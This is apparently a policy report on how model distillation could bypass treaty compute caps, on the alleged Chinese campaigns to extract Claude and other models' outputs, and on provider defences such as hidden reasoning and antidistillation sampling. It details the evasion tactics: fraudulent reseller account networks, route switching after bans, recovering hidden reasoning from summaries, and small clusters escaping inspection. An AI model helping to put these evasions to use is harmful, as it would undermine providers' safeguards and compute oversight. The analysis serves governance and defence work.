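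**Counting only the student's run** is by far the easiest option to verify. An inspector can multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the hours they ran and the share of their capacity in use, then compare the result with the developer's estimate. A developer can't avoid the limit by using lower-precision arithmetic, because the draft counts the raw operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

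This rule misses almost all distillation. Cutting the monitoring threshold to 10²¹ would catch the example, but it would also subject any project that kept sixteen H100s busy for more than about 18 hours to inspection, including a great deal of ordinary university research. It would still miss the 1,000-trace recipe, which uses one-fortieth of that compute.

**Adding the generation of the data** sounds like a substantial correction, but the arithmetic shows otherwise. Suppose a developer draws k traces for each one it keeps and trains on the kept ones e times. Then

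generation / training = (k × teacher's active parameters) / (3 × e × student's parameters)

For the example, this is about 0.19k. Generation would use as much compute as training if the developer drew five traces for each one it kept, and the total would reach the monitoring threshold at 29. The share can be larger when synthetic text makes up much of a model's pretraining data. Epoch AI estimates that generating data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of its pretraining budget, and calls this a relatively extreme case.

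The rule would be easy to evade because it depends on knowing how many operations went into text that may have come from somebody else's servers. A customer of a closed model does not know how many parameters the model has, and an inspector in the customer's country has no access to the provider's records. Even inside a monitored data centre, generating traces looks much like answering customers, which the draft permits. Counting traces that anyone can download could also make a developer liable for computation it knew nothing about, but exempting them would let a developer avoid the rule by having somebody else publish the traces first.

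**Adding the teacher's training** is the only one of the three that catches the example, which is presumably why *Keep the Future Human* defines training computation this way. But it does so only if the limits are low. Koopmanschap and Barten list that proposal's thresholds as 10²⁵ for licensing and 10²⁷ for a ban, so a student of R1 would not need a licence, but a student of a much larger teacher would.

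The rule also counts far too much. A student trained on 1,000 of R1's traces would have almost the same total as one trained on 800,000, because R1's own training would make up nearly all of both totals. The total can even rise as the student gets worse. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the smallest student scored lower with each larger teacher, but the rule would have counted more compute each time.

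It is also unclear where the counting should stop. Some of *LIMO*'s solutions came from R1's own 32-billion-parameter student, so the *LIMO* model's total would include that student's compute and, through it, R1's. Unless the rule set a minimum amount of teacher text, the total for nearly every model trained on the recent web, including DeepSeek's own base model, would include the compute of the largest chatbots.

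Verification would depend heavily on developers' honesty, because ordinary text carries no reliable label showing which model wrote it, and most leading companies do not publish how much computation their models took. Inspectors could at least demand an account of where the data came from and punish a false one, but only for runs they monitored.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) offers a cruder alternative, which is to assume that reusing an existing model saves up to ten times the computation and to allow for that when applying a threshold. If a treaty multiplied the example's distillation run by ten, the total would be 1.5 × 10²² and the run would need monitoring. An inspector would have to know only that the developer had used distillation, not how the teacher was trained.

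But the factor of ten is a guess drawn from older models, and the savings in the cited cases range from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 50. A factor of ten would also leave the 1,000-trace recipe far below the threshold.

Their separate proposal for fine-tuning shows how quickly R1 changed the picture. They would count fine-tuning only if it used more than 15 percent of the original training computation. The figure comes from a scaling law in which loss falls as computation rises, with an exponent of 0.15. They judged a 2 percent fall in loss to be the smallest reliable improvement, and this takes

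0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the computation, or 14.4 percent more. Smaller amounts, they reasoned, rarely give a model new general abilities. They were writing at the end of 2024, only weeks before DeepSeek released R1. Its distillation run took about 0.04 percent of the base model's computation, more than 300 times less than their cut-off. The scaling law describes what happens when a developer adds more ordinary text, so it says nothing about the effect of adding a teacher's worked solutions.

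None of these rules is enough to stop developers from using distillation to get around the cap. The third would probably work best as a requirement to name the teacher models in training runs that inspectors already supervise. In unsupervised runs, it would mostly catch developers who report their teacher models truthfully.

### How the European Union counts

The European Union already has to apply such rules. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The provider must then test the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Act doesn't ban models above this threshold, so a counting mistake matters less than it would under a treaty.

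For this test, the European Commission counts nearly all computation that contributed to the model's abilities. This includes generating synthetic data that is not publicly available, even the samples that are discarded. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. If the developer starts from existing weights, the computation used to pretrain them counts too.

It leaves out the training of parent models used in distillation and of reward models, which grade answers during reinforcement learning. It also leaves out the generation of public synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. As a result, a developer who downloads a model and trains it further has to count all of that model's pretraining compute, while one who trains on the same model's answers counts none of it.

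In the R1-style example, the European total would be about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly all of it from the base model. The distillation and the traces add less than 0.1 percent. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent of the true figure, so a provider could leave out the distillation and stay well within that margin.

The distiller might not count as the model's provider. Someone who modifies an existing model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant, and the suggested test is whether the change used more than a third of the computation that trained the original model. In the example, that threshold would be 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about 750 times what the distillation used. If the distiller could not find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold would fall to a third of 10²³ operations for a base model without systemic risk, which is still more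 than 20 times what the distillation used. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test and expects more to do so as developers use more computation to modify models, but the computation needed to distill a model to a given result has fallen.

California's earlier Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had the same gap. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it covered a fine-tuned model only if the original had used more than 10²⁶ operations, and treated it as a new model only if fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10²⁵ further operations. The example would use about 1/20,000 of that second amount.

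### Whether inspectors could see the run

Scher and colleagues would require every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. Smaller clusters could stay where they are. The table shows how quickly clusters of different sizes could finish a distillation run under their assumptions about chip speed, which they call realistic but optimistic.

| Cluster size, in H100s | R1-style example | A run of 10²³ FLOP |
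|---|---|---|
| 16 | 27 hours | 73 days |
| 100 | 4 hours | 12 days |
| 1,000 | 26 minutes | 28 hours |
| 10,000 | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

A laboratory could therefore carry out an R1-style distillation without hidden chips. The training would take little more than a day on hardware that the draft exempts from monitoring, and it would not break any of the draft's training limits. The laboratory could also generate the traces on that hardware, because sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory and R1's parameters take up about 670. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training, since they sit idle much of the time while data arrives from memory. At a tenth of the efficiency assumed for training, generating the 4 billion tokens would take around two days, or nine days if the laboratory kept only a quarter of the text R1 generated.

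Concealment matters for bigger runs, and it would matter for small ones if a treaty lowered its thresholds to cover them. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a site must be before it becomes hard to detect. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building, so satellites can usually find the site. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with no unusual cooling outside, and millions of ordinary businesses each use a similar amount of electricity.

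They also cite a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found all the facilities above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. The sample was tiny, and they acknowledge that their 10,000-chip boundary rests on a single analysis of public material. Intelligence agencies may do better, but their work would be harder if a government actively hid its chips. In that case, the study could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

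The container of 100 chips is the worrying case. It could reach the draft's limit on post-training compute in 12 days and would pass it on the thirteenth. Human sources might still reveal it. Scher and colleagues would protect whistleblowers, interview researchers and trace chip sales, and they expect authorities to register all clusters above 100 chips within 100 days and the rest within two years. Small projects are also harder to find this way, because they buy fewer chips and employ fewer people.

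Inspectors would be more likely to succeed inside declared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten note that monitoring there works chip by chip, so a lower threshold would not in itself weaken it. But some proposed checks suit large runs better than small ones. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, which would let them run models but not train them, because training across many chips requires constant exchange of data. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model takes roughly 500 gigabytes of memory with standard methods, so it can fit on one or two eight-chip servers, and slow connections between servers would barely hinder it. The restriction would have to apply to the links inside each server, which would also slow the permitted use of large models.

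Lower thresholds would also have to keep falling. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Even if their restrictions on research stopped this trend, a threshold low enough to cover the 1,000-trace recipe would apply to seven hours of work on a single H100, and no inspection system in these proposals could find every H100.

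Records of queries to the teacher model may offer better evidence. Four billion tokens is a lot for a single API customer, and the provider has a record of every query. If the teacher is an open-weight model running on the state's own chips, outsiders have no such record to check.

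## The alleged extraction campaigns and how much they explain

Providers' query records are the main evidence in a dispute between American and Chinese AI companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of breaching their terms of service by distilling their models, and three US agencies have repeated and broadened the accusation. The public evidence that Chinese developers collected a great deal of text from American models is fairly strong. There is much less evidence about which models they trained on that text, and almost none about how much those models improved.

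### What the American companies allege

The first prominent accusation came in January 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1. According to Interconnects, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of getting around its API's restrictions to obtain reasoning traces, which the API normally hides. Bloomberg reported that security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had seen people they believed were linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024. OpenAI later told the US House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to Just Security, an online journal of security law and policy.

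Anthropic gave the first detailed figures on 23 February 2026, when it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It did not define an exchange, but presumably meant one request and its answer. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, aimed at programming and using software tools. Moonshot made more than 3.4 million, on agents, coding, data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek made about 150,000, on reasoning, grading and rewriting politically sensitive questions in a form acceptable to Chinese censors.

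Anthropic says it identified the companies "with high confidence" from network addresses, data attached to the requests and the infrastructure behind them. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic traced the request data to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

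Any keen customer might switch to a new model within a day, so the switch alone proves little. Anthropic's stronger evidence is that hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. It is hard to think of an ordinary business that would need to do this.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. This makes campaigns harder to detect. It also makes them harder to count, because some of the traffic from a suspicious account may belong to somebody else. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by SCSP, a Washington think tank that works on competition with China, warns that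 using such a reseller does not prove that a customer is distilling.

Anthropic made the largest accusation in a letter to US politicians dated 10 June, which Reuters saw and Euronext carried. Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account, which is no more than a busy programmer might make. Few of the accounts would have looked suspicious on their own, so the accusation depends on how well Anthropic linked them to one another and to Alibaba.

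Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the report covers seven Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi.

All these totals come from Anthropic, and its February post contains no logs that others could use to check them. SCSP treats them as lower bounds, since a provider can count only what it detects. They could also be too high if Anthropic attributed other customers' traffic to the campaigns.

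Anthropic has political and financial interests in the matter. It supports export controls on advanced chips. In February it argued that people unaware of distillation wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed, and that distillation on this scale itself requires advanced chips. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, connected the Alibaba dispute with Anthropic's planned public offering and the question of whether its technical lead is defensible. The offering gives Anthropic some reason not to exaggerate, because accusing others of copying its models also means admitting to investors that the models can be copied.

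### The US government's case

The White House made the accusation too in April 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Kratsios had sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors, shortly before President Trump was due to visit Beijing. A State Department cable soon named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model, to build Kimi K3 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026).

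On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory that remains the US government's most detailed public statement on the campaigns. The agencies allege that six Chinese companies have taken billions of tokens from American models through millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* set out the claims company by company. The table lists these claims beside Anthropic's earlier counts.

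| Company | Exchanges with Claude, as Anthropic counted them in February and June | Teachers and students, according to the agencies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models, for V3 and R1 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 18 American models, for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Claude and Gemini models, for M2 |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Claude and GPT-5, for Qwen's customer service and agent skills |
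| StepFun | not named | Claude and GPT-5 models, for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | not named | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies also say the companies spread their requests over many accounts, cloud platforms and resellers, and automatically switched routes when a provider blocked one. They wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not accuse the government of running them. SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented this awareness as an inference, without direct evidence. According to CyberScoop's summary, the agencies believe Beijing tacitly encouraged the campaigns.

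Of the teacher models that SecureWorld lists for DeepSeek, only some of the GPT-4 variants are old enough to have been used to train the original V3 or R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but the list also includes Claude 3.7, which came out in February 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out that August. The agencies may mean the updates that DeepSeek released later in 2025 under the same names. In that case, the claim about DeepSeek is plausible but does not explain the results that made the company famous.

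The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported cost of about $5.6 million for training V3 misleading, because it leaves out the data that DeepSeek acquired by distillation. The figure does leave out a lot, including DeepSeek's own earlier research, as the company said when it published the figure. But the distilled data would have been cheap. In 2025 Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens for text written by its mid-sized Claude models. At that price, DeepSeek would have had to buy more than 370 billion tokens to double its reported cost. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted would have cost about $56,000 even if each answer ran to 25,000 tokens. DeepSeek avoided the cost of training the teacher model, which no customer pays in full.

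The agencies may well have intelligence they cannot publish, so the lack of public proof doesn't show that they are wrong. But they were also writing in support of a policy. The advisory cites two White House memoranda, one of them on hostile distillation, and SecureWorld sees the advisory as part of a broader administration campaign.

### What Chinese researchers have published

Query logs can show that somebody collected a model's answers, but not whether or how they were used. Some of the best evidence on this comes from Chinese researchers who openly described their training data. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and AsiaOne carried the findings in November in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

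In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on these examples. Alibaba's researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, a group from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents, then trained a smaller model to organise such teams.

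Reuters found that the practice had since spread from universities into industry. Chinese companies have written software to automate it, and specialist workers prepare the material. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it appeals to developers short of computing power because they can keep the answer to one expensive query and train on it as often as they like. A state whose computing power was capped would have the same motive.

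An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

These papers show that Chinese developers used the outputs of American models to build their own. But the projects are small or specialised, and none of the three described above produced a flagship model such as Kimi K3. A company that knew it was breaking a provider's terms would also be less likely to write a paper about it. The review is therefore good evidence that distillation is common in China, but weak evidence about whether the leading companies used it for their best models.

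Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but AsiaOne reports that they don't instruct companies to distil American models. The Shanghai researchers who used o1 warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

### The replies

The accused companies have mostly stayed silent. None of the three had answered Anthropic's February charges when TechInformed reported them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six responded to requests for comment on the September advisory. Their silence is weak evidence that the charges are true, since any answer could be used against a company that faces possible sanctions or lawsuits.

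In 2025, DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 had not copied OpenAI's reasoning examples. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said he could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples. But other laboratories had since reproduced much of the method, which suggested to him that DeepSeek hadn't needed them.

R1-Zero, which learned to reason without any teacher's traces, supports DeepSeek's account. Chatbot answers in the pretraining text could still have made the base model better to begin with, as DeepSeek more or less conceded. DeepSeek's denial also covers only R1, so it could be true even if Anthropic is right about DeepSeek's later use of Claude.

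Beijing has publicly rejected the charges. Its embassy in Washington called the April memo's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. An embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, described the September advisory as a deliberate attack on Chinese AI. After Kratsios accused Moonshot in July, China replied that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

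Chinese officials were less absolute in private. US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu that same month. A US official familiar with the talks told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique but said it was open to acting where the conduct amounted to intellectual property theft. It made no concrete commitments.

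Some of the criticism came from outside China. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers had pointed to the lack of evidence behind Kratsios's claim, and that some had cited K3's technical innovations. Those innovations do not rule out extraction, since a company can invent a better architecture and still train the model on Claude's answers.

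*Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* (Xu, 2026) draws on visits to most of China's leading laboratories, including the three that Anthropic had accused in February. Xu, an investor who writes about Chinese technology, disputes the common belief that China has an advantage in data for training frontier models. If Xu is right, the laboratories have a strong reason to buy a foreign model's answers as a source of good training data.

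Defenders of the Chinese companies also point out that American developers benefit from Chinese work. Thinking Machines Lab ran its on-policy distillation experiments on Alibaba's Qwen3, and Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that the company relied a good deal on Qwen for customer service. Alibaba allows everyone to use its models this way, which is very different from using Claude through false accounts. Still, the Chinese companies return some of what they take, because their American rivals can study the published weights and methods.

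American developers' own record also weakens their complaint that the campaigns were unfair. Fortune (2026) discussed Anthropic's accusations alongside the $1.5 billion the company agreed to pay authors over pirated books. But that record is not evidence about whether the campaigns took place or what they achieved.

### How the gap narrowed

The agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have closed in on American ones. If this is true, foreign models are extremely valuable to a developer short of computing power, and losing access to them would be a serious setback.

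SCSP tracks the gap between the best Chinese and American models on an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The values are approximate because SCSP read them off a chart. The best Chinese model was about 26 points behind in September 2023 and about 3 points behind in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. By November 2025 the gap had grown to about 9 points. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158, a gap of 5.

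These dates don't fit the official's claim well. The agencies trace the campaigns back only to late 2024, but Chinese developers had closed about 23 of the 26 points by January 2025. The gap then tripled over the next ten months, while several of the alleged campaigns were under way.

The timing does not rule out the claim. The agencies wrote "at least" late 2024, so the campaigns may have started earlier, and researchers around the world were already training models on ChatGPT's answers in 2023. The gap might also have widened much further in 2025 if Chinese developers had not distilled American models. SCSP, which wants the United States to do more to counter distillation, concedes that convergence doesn't establish causation and that benchmark scores cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese engineering.

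Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks Chinese laboratories look a little closer to the frontier than they are because they approach benchmarks differently from American ones. If he is right, part of the apparent narrowing of the gap is not real and does not need explaining.

### What the collected text could do

Assuming each exchange yielded 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Lambert estimated that the MiniMax and Moonshot campaigns collected 150 to 400 billion tokens in total, most of them for MiniMax. Lambert helped build Olmo 3, an open American model whose fine-tuning set contained about 20 billion tokens, and thinks a set ten times as large would have been quite reasonable. The two campaigns could therefore have supplied all the fine-tuning data for a large modern model.

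The estimate depends heavily on the length of an exchange, which Anthropic didn't publish. R1's filtered reasoning traces averaged about 5,400 tokens, and at that length the two campaigns would have produced about 89 billion tokens. Many steps in an agent's session are even shorter, perhaps a brief comment and one command. The agencies wrote of "billions of tokens", which also suggests a smaller total, though they may have used the phrase loosely.

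Even 400 billion tokens would be only about 2 percent of the text that Alibaba used to pretrain the Qwen2.5 family. The campaigns cannot have replaced pretraining, so the companies still had to build strong base models. But the campaigns could have had a large effect on post-training, where a small amount of well-chosen text can change a model substantially. By the earlier arithmetic, a 32-billion-parameter student could train once on all 400 billion tokens and stay below the limit of 10²³ operations in the draft by Scher and colleagues, though the run would need approval.

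Lambert concluded that this much text could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he would not call it a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' abilities. Working out how to use another model's outputs is a research problem. The text also could not replace the companies' own reinforcement learning, which they do well, judging by their published work.

Lambert considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, and probably the work of a small team that much of the company knew nothing about. The number of exchanges alone isn't enough to show that they were negligible. At the lengths Lambert assumed, they would contain between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, not far short of the 4.3 billion that turned ordinary Qwen and Llama models into reasoning models. But those models hadn't already learned to reason, while DeepSeek by then had its own reasoning model and reinforcement learning,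 so the same amount of text would have added much less.

Lambert's explanation of why the companies distil is especially relevant to a cap on training. A company with more money than chips can in effect rent a provider's computing power by buying outputs from its API, which Lambert considers far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. American academics and small developers do much the same thing, which is one reason Lambert objects to the phrase "distillation attack". In *The distillation panic*, published in Interconnects, Lambert grants that some Chinese laboratories break into APIs' hidden outputs and that stopping them is important, but fears that the phrase will discredit a technique on which open research depends. Lambert builds open models and so has a stake in this argument, but no obvious reason to get the token count wrong.

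### Distillation among other causes

Toner reached a similar conclusion in Senate testimony in April 2026. Toner called the evidence that Chinese companies distil American models strong and thought the practice clearly helped them, but considered it "unlikely" to be the only or even the primary reason they could follow American companies so quickly. Toner thought several other factors, some legitimate and some not, were at least as important.

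One explanation is that Chinese researchers are inventive, and Toner warned against making policy on the assumption that they only steal. Another is that ideas leak when researchers change employers, since the secret of a training method may fit in a single sentence. Spies and hackers take other secrets. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and stole details of its technology, and in January 2026 a US court convicted a former Google employee, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage over confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips.

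DeepSeek's progress in 2024 shows how much a company can gain from an idea without any stolen text. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 that September and said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning. Every competitor then knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek published its own version four months later. Neither a cap on training nor an API restriction would stop such hints from spreading.

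Toner and Lambert both gave their assessments before Anthropic accused Alibaba in June. That accusation involves more exchanges than the three earlier ones combined. At the exchange lengths Lambert assumed, these would add 290 to 720 billion tokens and bring the total for all four companies to between about 450 billion and 1.1 trillion. Distillation therefore looks more important than it did in the spring, at least for training agents. But the accusation does not change when the earlier narrowing happened, or the need for a strong base model and reinforcement learning.

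Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed the US official's claim when Reuters compiled its review in November. They called distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither they nor the official offered figures. On the public evidence, distillation has probably sped up Chinese post-training noticeably, especially for agents and programming, but it probably wasn't the main reason the gap closed by early 2025. There is too little evidence to judge its role since mid-2025.

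### Evidence that could settle the question

The cleanest test would be to train a model twice, from the same base and with the same amount of computation, once with the text from American models and once without it. In the second run, the developer would have to replace that text with the best alternative it could get, such as answers from its own models or from open-weight ones. Otherwise the test would measure the value of having any teacher, rather than Claude in particular. Only the Chinese companies could run this test, and they have strong reasons not to publish the result.

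American providers could run a rougher test. Anthropic knows when it banned each group of accounts and which skills their requests targeted. If a company's progress in those skills slowed soon after it lost access, while its other skills kept improving, that would be good evidence that it had depended on Claude. However, Just Security notes that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, so access may never have stopped long enough to cause a detectable slowdown.

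Comparing skills without an interruption is less informative. Distillation should have helped most with agents, coding and tool use, which the campaigns focused on, but every developer has focused on those skills since 2025, including those with no need to distil a rival's model.

Anthropic could use the method that Liu and colleagues used to trace a distilled model's sentences to help identify a Chinese model's teacher, with Claude as the suspected source. This requires access to the Chinese company's base model, which may not be public. The method also works less well if the model's pretraining text included Claude's answers from the open web. For the same reason, a Chinese model introducing itself as Claude is very weak evidence of distillation. Even a convincing match would show only where a habit came from, not how much it raised the model's benchmark scores.

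If outside researchers can get the same abilities from a company's published method without using text generated by American models, the company did not need distillation to reach them, though it may still have used it. This is essentially Tunstall's argument about R1. It would be hard to reproduce a model like Kimi K3 this way, because its training is much larger than R1's and involves many private datasets and practice environments.

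Knowing how much distillation contributed to progress at Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek would not directly show how much it would contribute in a state under the draft agreement's cap. These companies pretrain large base models and run reinforcement learning on a scale that the agreement would forbid. A capped state would have to give up much of that work, so distillation would probably account for a larger share of its progress, even if it made less progress overall.

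## Changing what the model shows: hidden reasoning, altered outputs and watermarks

A provider can keep its API open but try to make its answers less useful for training other models. It can hide the model's reasoning, choose the model's words so that a student model learns less from them, or quietly give worse answers to accounts it suspects of distilling. It can also watermark the text so that a student trained on it carries a detectable trace, though this only helps to prove distillation after it has happened. Honest customers often receive the same text as distillers, so most of these measures also make the service worse for them.

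### Hidden and summarised reasoning

Student models learn so much from reasoning traces that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now withhold the full traces. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls them a prime target in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). According to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026), the API usually returns a summary of the reasoning, followed by the unaltered final answer. Of the three commercial models tested in that paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the most concise summaries and GPT-5 mini the most verbose.

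In an experiment reported in *The Distillation Game* (May 2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on the outputs of three commercial models. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training material | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 1.01 |
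| Questions and answers only | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78 | 14.83 |

The student learned less from summaries than from full traces, but it still improved appreciably, and generally more than from answers alone. Elsewhere the paper describes the whole experiment as one on "commercial frontier-model summaries". The three APIs normally hide full traces, so even the best students in the table may have learned from edited versions of the teachers' reasoning.

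The jump on GSM8K probably overstates the value of the traces. A model that solves fewer than one in a hundred school arithmetic problems is probably failing to follow the task, and much of what it learned may have been to write out its working before answering. On MATH, training the student on traces added only one to five points over training it on questions and answers. Providers that hide the trace also usually still return a worked solution, which teaches more than a bare answer.

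In the paper's other experiments, the same student learned from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model, which anyone can download and whose reasoning is fully visible. The student scored about 57 percent on GSM8K and 15 percent on MATH, which matched or beat most of the results from the closed models. At this level, hiding the closed models' traces would not hinder a distiller. Hiding them could matter more for a strong student working on problems that no open-weight teacher can solve.

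Outsiders have sometimes obtained reasoning traces that a provider meant to keep hidden. Even when the traces stay hidden, the summaries may reveal enough to train a student model. Javaheri and colleagues trained one group of small students on full traces and another on material derived only from the summaries and answers that the APIs return. In a controlled test with an open-weight teacher, the second group did worse at first, but the gap essentially disappeared after further reinforcement learning. The two groups also finished at similar levels when the teachers were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. Students apparently learn from the summaries which steps lead to a solution, and reinforcement learning then makes them reliable at carrying out those steps.

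Providers could cut more out of their answers, but this quickly hurts customers. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs all of its steps, and so does a distiller. Withholding answers is easier to justify in a narrow field where few customers need them. For example, Anthropic stops Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity queries, and Javaheri and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that this foiled a rival's attempt to improve its model's hacking skills.

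### Antidistillation sampling

A provider can also leave the reasoning visible and change which tokens the model picks as it writes. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) looked for text that the teacher is still likely to produce but that makes a student trained on it worse at a chosen task. The provider doesn't know which model the distiller will train, so it uses a small open-weight model as a proxy for it. The method has four steps.

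1. The provider chooses a task to protect, such as mathematics, and computes g, the direction in which a small change to the proxy's parameters φ would raise its loss on that task fastest.
2. It saves a second copy of the proxy, moved a tiny distance ε in that direction. This copy is slightly worse at the task.
3. At each position in the answer, it runs both copies on the text so far and computes a score for every possible next token y:

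Δ(y) = [log p(y; φ + εg) − log p(y; φ)] / ε

4. It adds this score, multiplied by a strength λ, to the teacher's log probability, and draws the next token from the result:

q′(y) ∝ exp(log q(y)/T + λΔ(y))

Here q is the teacher's distribution and T is the temperature. A token has a positive score if the worsened copy of the proxy gives it a higher probability than the proxy does, so training on that token pushes the proxy towards the worsened copy. The score approximates how much one training step on the token would raise the proxy's loss on the protected task. Computing this directly would require a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary at every position, whereas comparing the two copies requires only two runs of a small model.

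Suppose, in an invented example, that the teacher would take a useful step 90 percent of the time and digress 10 percent of the time, and that λΔ is −1 for the useful step and +1 for the digression. At a temperature of 1, the weights become 0.9 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.33 and 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27, so the teacher takes the useful step only 55 percent of the time. The method must harm the teacher's own answers to some extent because it makes useful steps less likely.

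Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the teacher, a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student, so the defence had to work against a student from another family. They compared it with raising the teacher's temperature, which also spoils the traces. Raising the temperature enough to push the student below its pre-distillation score cut the teacher's accuracy to 20 percent. Antidistillation sampling also pushed the student below that score, but the teacher still got 70 percent right.

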